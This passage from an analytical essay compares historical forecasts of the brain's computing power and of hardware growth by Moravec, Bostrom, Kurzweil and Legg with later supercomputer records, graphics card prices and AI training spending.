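Moravec replied that he would gladly use another part of the brain if he had a convincing computer equivalent for it. He defended using volume on the basis that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have maximised computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He accepted that the retina might be unrepresentative, but argued that the error could go either way. The retina may do more computing for its volume than average brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, which may have left evolution more room to improve it.

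One advantage of Moravec's method is that it starts from what the whole retina accomplishes, so his figure covers every mechanism inside it, known or unknown. He made this point in reply to another commentator, Paul Hughes, who thought that microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, might take part in the brain's computing and raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. The argument works only if Moravec was right about what the retina does. Carlsmith lists several things it does besides detecting edges and motion, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and signaling when an expected flash fails to appear.

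Neural networks that predict the signals of retinal cells need far more computation than Moravec estimated for the retina. Carlsmith examined two of them and estimated that they would take 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, against Moravec's 10^9. Scaling these two figures up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treated this as weak evidence, because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large and he was very unsure how much more computation a full retina would need than a small patch. The networks also reproduce the cells' exact pattern of firing, which may take much more work than extracting the same information from the image. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do, and needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten pictures a second. It must do some of the retina's work to classify them,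 so it is hard to believe that the retina's job requires 10^13 FLOP/s.

### Counting synapses

The alternative method multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which signals cross each one and the computation per signal. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used 10^15 synapses and ten impulses a second, which gives 10^16 operations per second. According to the 2008 Future of Humanity Institute report, Kurzweil's 1999 figure came from 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The next table compares these inputs with Bostrom's and Carlsmith's.

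| Estimate | Synapses | Signals or calculations per synapse per second | Allowance for each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 operation | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17, given as 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 operation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 |

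The largest disagreement is about how often neurons signal. Bostrom's 100 signals a second is 100 to 1,000 times Carlsmith's average. Carlsmith allowed that the true average might be nearer ten but strongly doubted that it was 100. Combining Bostrom's synapse count with Carlsmith's rate and one operation per signal gives 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a range that includes Moravec's 10^14. So most of the thousandfold gap between Moravec's retina-based estimate and Bostrom's synapse-based one comes from an assumption about how often the average neuron signals.

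Bostrom regarded 10^17 as close to a maximum. He thought the true value could be much lower because the brain seems to contain a lot of redundancy, with large pools of neurons firing together so that their signal is not lost in the noise. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, which reprints a passage from the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, also reaches 10^17, by multiplying "up to" 100 billion neurons, 10,000 connections and 100 firings a second. It then reduces the result to 10^16 because a brain does not work at full capacity all the time. For comparison, it uses 10^11 operations per second, the power of a top personal computer of the time, to represent the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that existing machines were already fast enough.

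Sandberg's own estimate in 1998 used groups of neurons instead of single cells. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 neurons and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, this gives 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS. The result is a hundred times Moravec's figure, but it too depends on a rate of 100 signals per second. Moravec objected to all such counts because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

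Carlsmith illustrated the problem with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might count one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Its actual capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. A synapse might be more like a transistor than a whole arithmetic operation, in which case counting synapses greatly overstates the computing power needed to match the brain. The count could also be too low if a synapse or neuron does more than it assumes.

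### The comparison with Deep Blue

Moravec supported his estimate with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special-purpose chips processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which would explain why the two were so closely matched.

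But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. Moravec got one-thirtieth by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he was trying to confirm. Using Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 instead would give an efficiency of about one part in 7,000, and Bostrom's 10^17 would give about one in 33,000. It is hard to say why either is less plausible than one-thirtieth. Such efficiencies can be very low. Moravec's paper rated a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, so by his own estimate of the brain, people do arithmetic with an efficiency below one part in 10^14.

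At most, the comparison counts against estimates below 3 × 10^12, such as Moravec's original 10^12, and only if no program could play as well as Deep Blue with less computation. A program that needed a tenth as much would lower Kasparov's implied efficiency to one in 300, even though his brain had not changed.

The figure of 3 million MIPS also measures only what Deep Blue's chips could do in chess. Moravec rated the machine's general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who commented on the paper, guessed that a good desktop computer could match Deep Blue with less than $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips added. If special-purpose speed counted in full, his guess would imply that a few thousand dollars could already buy one-thirtieth of the brain's computing power in 1998.

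### Limits from energy and communication

Merkle tried to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power using its energy supply. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he assumed that about 10 of them go into useful signalling. From the electrical properties of nerve fibres, he calculated that sending an impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts could therefore power at most 2 × 10^15 of these one-millimetre steps each second.

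To convert steps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, or one millimetre per synapse, so his limit on synapse operations is also about 2 × 10^15 per second. This conversion is rough, but the energy calculation is a useful check on estimates that assume high firing rates. Bostrom's synapse count and firing rate give 5 × 10^16 signals per second before he multiplies by five bits per signal, which is already about 25 times Merkle's energy-based limit.

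Merkle also made his own estimate from the retina, using neuron ratios of 100 to 10,000, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Taking all three methods together, he put the brain's raw computing power between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. Moravec's later figure and Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10^16 both fall within this range.

AI Impacts (2015) compared brains and computers by how fast they pass information around a network, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links information crosses each second. It estimated 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS for the brain. This would correspond to 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s if brains had the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as computers. AI Impacts had not investigated whether they do, so the conversion is less reliable than the TEPS estimate.

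### Copying a brain takes much more

In a 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom asked how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain, which means running a detailed software copy of a particular person's brain. The answer depends on how much biological detail the copy must include.

| What the emulation models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
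| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity in separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Chemicals taking part in metabolism | 10^25 |
| Behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on the subject, participants seemed to agree that the right level was between the second and fourth rows. Those levels require at least 10,000 times the computing power Moravec estimated. The estimates are not directly comparable, though, because an emulation has to reproduce how a brain works, while the *Mind Children* method allows any program that gives the same behaviour, even a simpler one.

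Part of the gap also comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. The 10^18 figure assumes 1,000 updates a second, whether or not a signal arrives. Carlsmith's lower figures count a synapse only when a signal crosses it, and he noted that switching to 1,000 updates a second would raise his starting point to between 10^17 and 10^18. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) still calls the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain" and cites the 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

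### Carlsmith's review and newer estimates

Carlsmith estimated for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be required.

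A computer model of the brain has to calculate when each neuron fires, as well as the signals crossing synapses. For the whole brain, the simplest kind of artificial neuron would need about 10^13 FLOP/s, while a standard biological model, the Hodgkin-Huxley model, would need about 10^17. Carlsmith thought the biological model was probably more detailed than necessary. The main evidence against this view was a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer neural network to predict the output of one detailed simulated neuron. Running such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was cautious about the study because the result was new and the researchers expected that a smaller network might be enough.

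He found the reasons for lower figures more persuasive overall. Recordings suggest, for example, that only about ten independent variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, so a program might not need to track each neuron. But he also warned that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

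Later estimates have not narrowed the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the hardest tasks. Because the brain is so efficient, the paper then raises the figure to about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with a hundredfold uncertainty in each direction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and says there is "no canonical answer" to how much computation a brain does.

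*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes that each neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate possible given the pause it needs after each firing, and that each firing takes 1,000 to 10,000 operations. The estimate is therefore a theoretical peak, and a brain in ordinary use may need less.

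Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is at the low end of current estimates but still within Carlsmith's range. Kurzweil's 10^16 is closer to the figures most often used now. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either, but the difference shifts the predicted date when hardware matches the brain by only about a decade.

### What current AI models use

Language models provide a different test, because the compute needed to run them is easy to estimate. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025) gives the rule as about two operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate.

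DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. It therefore needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token. Writing 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person speaks, takes 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. That is 27 times less than Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second, or about eight times less after converting his instructions to FLOP. The next table shows how the result changes with the model's size and speed.

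| Active parameters | 10 tokens a second | 50 tokens a second | 200 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (DeepSeek R1) | 7.4 × 10^11 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| 200 billion | 4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^13 |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^14 |

A model needs a trillion active parameters to reach 10^14 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have generally not published the sizes of their leading models, so it is uncertain how close they come to that size. The approximation also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. Models can also process a prompt much faster than they generate text. R1 would pass 10^14 FLOP/s while processing about 1,400 prompt tokens a second. Still, for a single model generating text at a conversational speed, Moravec's figure is about right or somewhat high. Bostrom's 10^17 FLOP/s would require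 a quadrillion active parameters at 50 tokens a second.

R1 also has much less memory than Moravec expected. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 0.67 terabytes, roughly 1/150 of the 100 terabytes he calculated for the brain.

These comparisons can show that an estimate is higher than necessary, but not that it is too low. If a model does a kind of work as well as people on 10^13 FLOP/s, that is enough for the work, even if a brain uses more. If the model needs 10^16, a better program might need less. R1 can write software and solve difficult mathematics problems, so at least some skilled intellectual work needs well under 10^14 FLOP/s. But R1 works only with text, and Moravec's estimate was meant to cover everything a brain does, including seeing and controlling a body.

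A model that matched people at everything on exactly 10^14 FLOP/s would show that Moravec's figure was a good guide to the hardware needed to run human-level AI, which is what his forecast required. It would not prove that he had estimated the brain's computing power correctly, because the model's method might be more or less efficient than the brain's.

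## Hardware growth, predicted and actual

The hardware dates are the easiest part of these forecasts to check, because the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The ranking uses LINPACK, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Legg's graph also used LINPACK scores, and Bostrom's "ops" are close enough to compare with them.

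### Record supercomputers

| Speed (FLOP/s) | First machine on the list to pass it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L, 2005 | Bostrom: 2004 to 2008 | within the range |
| 10^17 | Summit, June 2018 | Bostrom: 2015 to 2024 | within the range |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | Fugaku, June 2020 | Bostrom's unrounded figure, same dates | within the range |
| 10^18 | Frontier, June 2022 | Legg: by 2020 | about two years late |
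| 10^20 | none (record in November 2026: 2.2 × 10^18) | Legg: before 2030 | almost certain to fail |

Both of Bostrom's ranges were right. LLNL, the American weapons laboratory that housed IBM's BlueGene/L, announced in March 2005 that the machine had scored 1.35 × 10^14 with only half of it installed. TOP500's *June 2005* (2005) listed it at 1.37 × 10^14. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) listed the American machine Summit at 1.22 × 10^17. According to ServerWatch's *Top500 supercomputer list crowns new US champ* (2018), China's Sunway TaihuLight had led for the previous two years with 9.3 × 10^16, just short of the 10^17 threshold.

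The supercomputer speed record doubled every 15 months on average from Bostrom's starting machine of December 1997 to Frontier in June 2022, midway between the 12 and 18 months he had assumed. Some of this growth came from bigger budgets. Bostrom mentioned a government order for a $94 million machine capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second, while Frontier cost about $600 million. Based on those two prices, adjusted for inflation, price-performance doubled roughly every 18 months.

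Bostrom's later essay also correctly predicted 10^17 operations per second before 2019, but partly because two errors cancelled out. IBM's Roadrunner was the first machine to reach his starting speed of 10^15, in June 2008, about three years later than he assumed. The record speed then doubled every 17 months instead of every two years, which made up for the late start.

Legg did slightly worse. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his graph put the first machine with 10^18 FLOP/s, or one exaflop, at 2019, and he predicted about that speed by 2020. The TOP500 leader at the end of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, had 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so his prediction was too high by a factor of little more than two, over a decade in which the record grew more than 200-fold. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) called Frontier, with 1.102 exaflops, "the first true exascale machine". There may have been earlier ones, as insideHPC's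 *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) reported that by many accounts China already had two exascale machines that it had not submitted to the list, one of them running for more than a year.

His second prediction, 10^20 FLOP/s before 2030, looks much worse. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gave first place to China's LineShine, with 2.198 exaflops, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported the same score in November. The record has only doubled since June 2022. It would have to double every seven months to reach 10^20 FLOP/s by the end of 2029.

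But the list no longer shows the largest computers in the world. Only 27 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever, and Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, linked the low number to AI data centres taking up the new hardware. AI companies mostly don't submit their machines to the list. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at one site in 2024. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the site's theoretical peak was about 10^20. Even on 64-bit numbers its peak would have been more than twice LineShine's. The 16-bit peak reached Legg's number five years early, but he was using a different measure, which will probably not reach it in time.

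### What a supercomputer cost

Moravec predicted in 1988 that a $10 million machine would perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech's cluster of Macintosh computers met this prediction in 2003. TOP500 (2003) listed the cluster at 1.03 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and GCN (2004), a magazine about government computing, put its cost at $5.2 million. That is about $3.3 million in 1988 dollars, a third of Moravec's price, and the cluster came six years before his deadline. On the trend he drew in the book, such a machine should still have cost over $150 million in 2003, so he was too pessimistic about prices by a factor of about 30.

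Moravec's forecast from the 1970s, by contrast, was about fifteen years too early. He expected 10^12 operations per second to cost a million dollars by 1988 at the latest. At the price Virginia Tech paid, that much computing power cost about half a million dollars in late 2003, so it probably cost a million about a year earlier.

In the 2008 brain emulation report, one trend had $1 million buying 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and a slower one, based on commodity computers, had it doing so in 2023. At Frontier's 2022 price, that much LINPACK speed cost about $540,000, so the price probably reached $1 million around 2020. The slower trend was therefore much more accurate. The faster trend also had $1 million buying 10^18 FLOP/s by 2019, but that speed still cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2022.

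### One machine, several speeds

The computer LineShine has at least three official speeds. It scores 2,198 petaflops (10^15 FLOP/s each) on the LINPACK benchmark, 22 on HPCG and 7,920 on HPL-MxP. The highest score is 360 times the lowest.

HPCG gives low scores because the computer's arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for scattered numbers to be fetched from memory. LINPACK reuses each number many times after fetching it. HPL-MxP solves a problem like LINPACK's but does most of the arithmetic with shorter numbers, then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. The circuitry needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a chip has room for many more 16-bit multipliers than 64-bit ones. Neural networks tolerate the resulting rounding errors well. According to Fujitsu, HPL-MxP was introduced only in November 2019, under the name HPL-AI, to take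 account of the low-precision arithmetic used in AI.

The choice of benchmark affects whether these predictions count as correct. The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2020) reported that Fugaku scored 1.421 exaflops on HPL-AI in June 2020, which would make Legg's 2020 date correct. But Legg had plotted LINPACK scores, so he should be graded on Fugaku's LINPACK score, which was only 0.416 exaflops. On HPCG, no computer has reached even 10^17 flops, so Bostrom's upper range, which ended in 2024, would count as a failure.

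Moravec used yet another unit, instructions per second. An instruction may add two numbers, move one to memory or decide what the program does next, so it often does no arithmetic. A modern instruction can also work on many numbers at once. A 16-core desktop processor running at 5 billion cycles a second, with each core completing at most eight instructions per cycle, can reach at most 640,000 MIPS. That is less than 1% of the 100 million MIPS Moravec thought necessary. A graphics card in the same computer may do 100 times as much arithmetic as one would expect from the processor's instruction count, but only on work that can be split into thousands of identical pieces.

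No single unit is correct for comparing a computer with a brain. For AI, operations of 16 bits or fewer seem the most relevant, since developers use these to train and run models. LINPACK is better for judging whether a forecaster extrapolated the trend correctly, because its definition has stayed the same.

### Computers for $1,000

The next table gives the list prices of some Nvidia graphics cards at launch and their peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, from the company's specifications. The speeds leave out an option that doubles the advertised number by skipping zeros.

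| Card and launch date | List price | Price in 2025 dollars | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX Titan X, March 2015 | $999 | $1,340 | 0.2 | 6.6 | no faster than 32-bit | not supported |
| RTX 2080 Ti, September 2018 | $999 | $1,260 | 0.4 | 13 | 108 | 430 |
| RTX 3080, September 2020 | $699 | $850 | 0.5 | 30 | 119 | 476 |
| RTX 4080, November 2022 | $1,199 | $1,280 | 0.8 | 49 | 195 | 780 |
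| RTX 5080, January 2025 | $999 | $999 | 0.9 | 56 | 225 | 900 |

These are theoretical peaks, and real programs run slower. Even on LINPACK, a benchmark for which engineers tune their machines carefully, LineShine reaches 80% of its peak and the American machine Aurora 51%. Shops often charged more than the list price for cards, especially in 2020 and 2021. A card also needs a computer around it, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $1,950 in early 2025, which leaves enough to buy one.

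In 1988 Moravec predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform 10^13 operations per second by 2030. This came true at least a decade early. Legg noted at the end of 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards already did about that much 32-bit arithmetic. By 2017 a single $699 card, the GTX 1080 Ti, exceeded 10^13 operations per second.

When hardware met Moravec's 1998 forecast of 10^14 instructions per second before 2030 depends on the numerical precision used. At 16 bits, the RTX 2080 Ti reached that speed in 2018. At 32 bits, the RTX 3080 reached it in 2020 if Moravec's figure is converted to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, as Grace did. Without the conversion, it took until January 2025, when Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 with 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The card alone cost $1,999, or just over $1,000 in 1998 dollars. At 64 bits, cards in this price range are still more than 50 times too slow.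 Moravec based his estimate on image-processing programs, which don't need 64-bit numbers, so it is fair to say that the hardware he predicted arrived between 2018 and 2025, well before his deadline.

Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of computer hardware in 2019 was much too optimistic. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, quotes the timeline in his 1999 book, which predicts that a $4,000 device (in 1999 dollars) will perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2019. That $4,000, about $6,100 in 2019 dollars, is four times the $1,000 he allowed elsewhere. The post compares the prediction with an Apple iMac Pro, whose processor might manage 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, nearly 2,000 times too slow. Graphics cards would have come closer but still fallen short. The table below assumes that the 2019 budget buys five RTX 2080 Tis, with about $1,100 left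 for the rest of the computer.

In 2005, Kurzweil lowered the target and changed the date. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, called *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, predicts that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Adjusted for inflation, that $1,000 would have paid for an RTX 4080 and a very basic computer.

| Kurzweil's forecast | Shortfall at 32-bit | Shortfall at 16-bit | Shortfall at 4-bit |
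|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^16 for $4,000 by 2019 | 300 times | 37 times | 9 times |
| 10^16 for $1,000 around 2023 | 205 times | 51 times | 13 times |

Kurzweil never specified a precision for his "calculations", but his predictions for both dates were too optimistic at every precision these cards offer. At 4-bit precision, even six RTX 5080s, bought in 2025 for about $6,000, would reach only a quarter of his 2019 target.

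Memory has fallen even further behind, though Bostrom expected speed to be the bottleneck. An RTX 5080 has only 16 gigabytes, about 1/6,000 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. That is one byte for every 3,500 operations per second at 32 bits, whereas Moravec relied on a one-to-one ratio. The card has about 15 times the arithmetic speed needed to run DeepSeek's R1 at 50 tokens a second, but holding the whole model at one byte per parameter would take 42 cards. So a $1,000 computer with enough arithmetic speed for Moravec's estimate of the brain doesn't have the memory to run a large language model that needs far less arithmetic.

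### How fast price-performance grew

In his *Scientific American* article, *Merging of mind and machine*, Kurzweil wrote that computer speed for a given cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He called this a law of accelerating returns, in which each generation of technology helps people build the next one sooner, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. His 2005 appendix relied heavily on this law, predicting that the price of one brain's worth of computing would fall from $1,000 in 2023 to one cent in 2037, which requires the price to halve every ten months.

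Moravec's chart covers 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would be a straight line. His curve bent upwards, as growth sped up from a thousandfold every twenty years to a thousandfold every ten. He saw "no sign of abatement" and thought the doubling time might shrink further. Legg, who compiled his own supercomputer data, accepted some evidence of faster-than-exponential growth but thought it unlikely to last much longer.

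AI Impacts estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years over the quarter-century to the mid-2010s, doubling every 14 months. But growth slowed towards the end of that period to tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or a doubling every three to five years. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics cards released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about two and a half years. Its newer estimate for AI chips is a doubling every 1.7 years since 2023, which is faster but still well short of the growth Moravec and Kurzweil expected.

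The result again depends on the unit. In 2019 AI Impacts looked at recent graphics card prices and found that a tenfold improvement would take about 17 years for 32-bit operations (doubling every five years), but only about 5 years for the combined 16-bit multiply-and-add operations that neural networks use (doubling every 18 months). Both rates are for the same kind of product over roughly the same period. The cards in the table above show a similar difference. From the Titan X to the RTX 5080, 32-bit speed per inflation-adjusted dollar doubled every 2.8 years, while speed per dollar at the fastest precision each card supports doubled every 16 months.

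Moravec's forecast held up despite the slowdown because he had allowed extra time. At the annual doubling he thought he was seeing, a personal computer would have matched the brain's computing power by 2017, but he predicted only that the hardware would arrive before 2030. Kurzweil included the acceleration in his calculation and allowed no extra time.

### What slowed, and what parallel chips made up

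Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Engineers could lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a chip could run at a higher clock speed (more cycles per second) without getting hotter. Then the voltage became so low that transistors leaked current even when switched off. Lowering it further made the leakage worse, and raising the clock speed at the same voltage produced too much heat. Desktop processors had reached 3 to 4 billion cycles per second by then, and twenty years later they run at only 5 or 6 billion.

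Chip designers instead used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. Legg wrote in the comments under his 2009 post that a processor's energy use rises approximately with the square of its clock speed, so a core running at a tenth of the speed uses about a hundredth of the energy. A hundred slow cores would therefore use about as much energy as one fast core and do ten times as much work, if the work can be divided among them.

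Comparing the Virginia Tech cluster of 2003 with LineShine shows how completely supercomputers came to depend on this.

| | Virginia Tech, 2003 | LineShine, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK speed (FLOP/s) | 1.03 × 10^13 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 214,000 times |
| Cores | 2,200 | 13,789,440 | 6,270 times |
| Clock speed (cycles per second) | 2.0 billion | 1.55 billion | 0.78 times |
| Operations per core per cycle | 2.3 | 103 | 44 times |

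The first change is the product of the last three. Clock speed fell, so the whole gain came from using more cores and having each core work on more numbers at a time. Electricity is now a serious constraint. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, 13 times as much as the Earth Simulator, the Japanese machine that led the list in 2003.

Bostrom anticipated this better than Moravec. He expected existing silicon technology to reach its physical limit in about 2007, which was too pessimistic, but he also argued that brain-like computation is so parallel that many moderately fast processors would be enough. Moravec expected another decade of progress from existing techniques, after which components based on quantum interference would gradually take over and might speed up progress again. Such components never replaced ordinary transistors in commercial chips. Hugo de Garis's prediction of one bit per atom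 by about 2020 also failed. Researchers at IBM stored a bit on a single atom in a laboratory in 2017, but no commercial memory comes close to that density.

Neural networks suited the new chips well because they consist mostly of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Legg had read a paper in which graphics cards trained large deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, about 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor. That gain equals nearly seven doublings, or ten years of progress at an 18-month doubling time. Researchers could get it only once, because it came from moving the work to a different kind of chip.

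Shortening numbers further can also add only limited speed. The RTX 5080 runs 16 times faster at 4 bits than at 32, but 4 bits can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit. This makes Kurzweil's remaining hardware prediction, 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s, hard to meet. Allowing for inflation since 2005, the RTX 5080 is about 70 times too slow even at 4 bits, a gap of about six doublings. Closing that gap would take until about 2035 at Epoch AI's rate of 1.7 years per doubling, or until about 2042 at the 2.8 years per doubling that 32-bit speed has taken since 2015. At that slower rate, a machine that did 10^17 operations per second at 32 bits would not arrive until the 2050s.

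## The cost of training and the money spent on it

More of the growth in AI developers' computing power has come from bigger budgets than from cheaper hardware, and the early forecasters did not expect those budgets. In 1998 Moravec argued that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person, because scientists needed such machines for physical simulations that no cheaper computer could run, and "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were already available to do human work. Neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom forecast that AI developers would have bigger computers than scientists, as they do now.

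### Training once and copying the result

Moravec's objection to the expensive machine assumes that it would produce only one artificial person. But the factory computers described in the same paper could produce millions of them, because engineers can copy what one machine has learned into others. The text and speech programs of the 1990s took months or years to train, but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. Moravec expected robots to get their programs and "arrays of settings" the same way.

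Companies now make language models in a similar way. The settings correspond to a model's parameters, and a company that has paid for them once can run as many copies as it has chips for. If Moravec had spread the price of his twenty-million-dollar machine over a million copies, it would have come to $20 each. His $1,000 threshold still makes sense for the computer that runs each copy, but it doesn't limit what a company should pay for training.

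He also underestimated how large the factory computer would have to be. He suggested that it be 1,000 times as powerful as his figure for the brain, which comes to 10^17 operations per second. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3 × 10^23 operations, which Moravec's factory computer would have finished in 36 days. His $1,000 computer, which only matched the brain, would have needed a century. But xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and the factory computer would need about 160 years for that.

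### What developers pay

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 at a cost of $490 million, using 246 million hours of H100 chip time, the equivalent of 100,000 chips running for 102 days. The estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so it could be far off.

The $490 million is roughly what it would cost to rent the chips at $2 an hour. Moravec's $20 million (about $39 million in 2025 dollars) was the price of buying a supercomputer, so it is fairer to compare it with the price of a data centre. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion, about 900 times Moravec's inflation-adjusted figure. That site has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. By November 2026 the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. Companies also use these sites to run experiments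 and serve customers, so only part of the price goes towards any one model.

The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 23% and 12% of the research computing budget. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the money, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

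This breakdown supports part of Moravec's reply to Hanson, that developing the software would take a lot of trial and error. But developers did not have to wait for cheap computers to do this work, because they could afford both large research teams and enough chips for large experiments.

Spending has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2025 was about $9 billion. According to figures Epoch AI collected, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, when its revenue was about $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, Anthropic spends the price of Moravec's supercomputer about every nine hours.

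These budgets made large training runs possible years earlier than cheaper chips alone would have. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the computation used to train them has grown fivefold, so cheaper computation contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year. If developers had kept to the budget for GPT-3 while chip price-performance doubled every 1.7 years, they could have afforded a training run of 10^26 operations in about 2034. xAI passed that number with Grok-3 in February 2025, between nine and ten years earlier.

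A bigger budget doesn't always lead to a bigger final training run, though. GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was because OpenAI got better returns from post-training, the training that follows a model's main pass through its text, and could not yet expand post-training to the scale of GPT-4.5.

### A lifetime of learning, calculated in hindsight

The classic forecasts did not estimate training compute. One can estimate it in hindsight by assuming that an AI needs as much computation to learn as a person's brain performs while growing up. A brain that does 10^14 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^23 operations. The next table gives the totals for other estimates of the brain's speed, along with a training run that reached each total.

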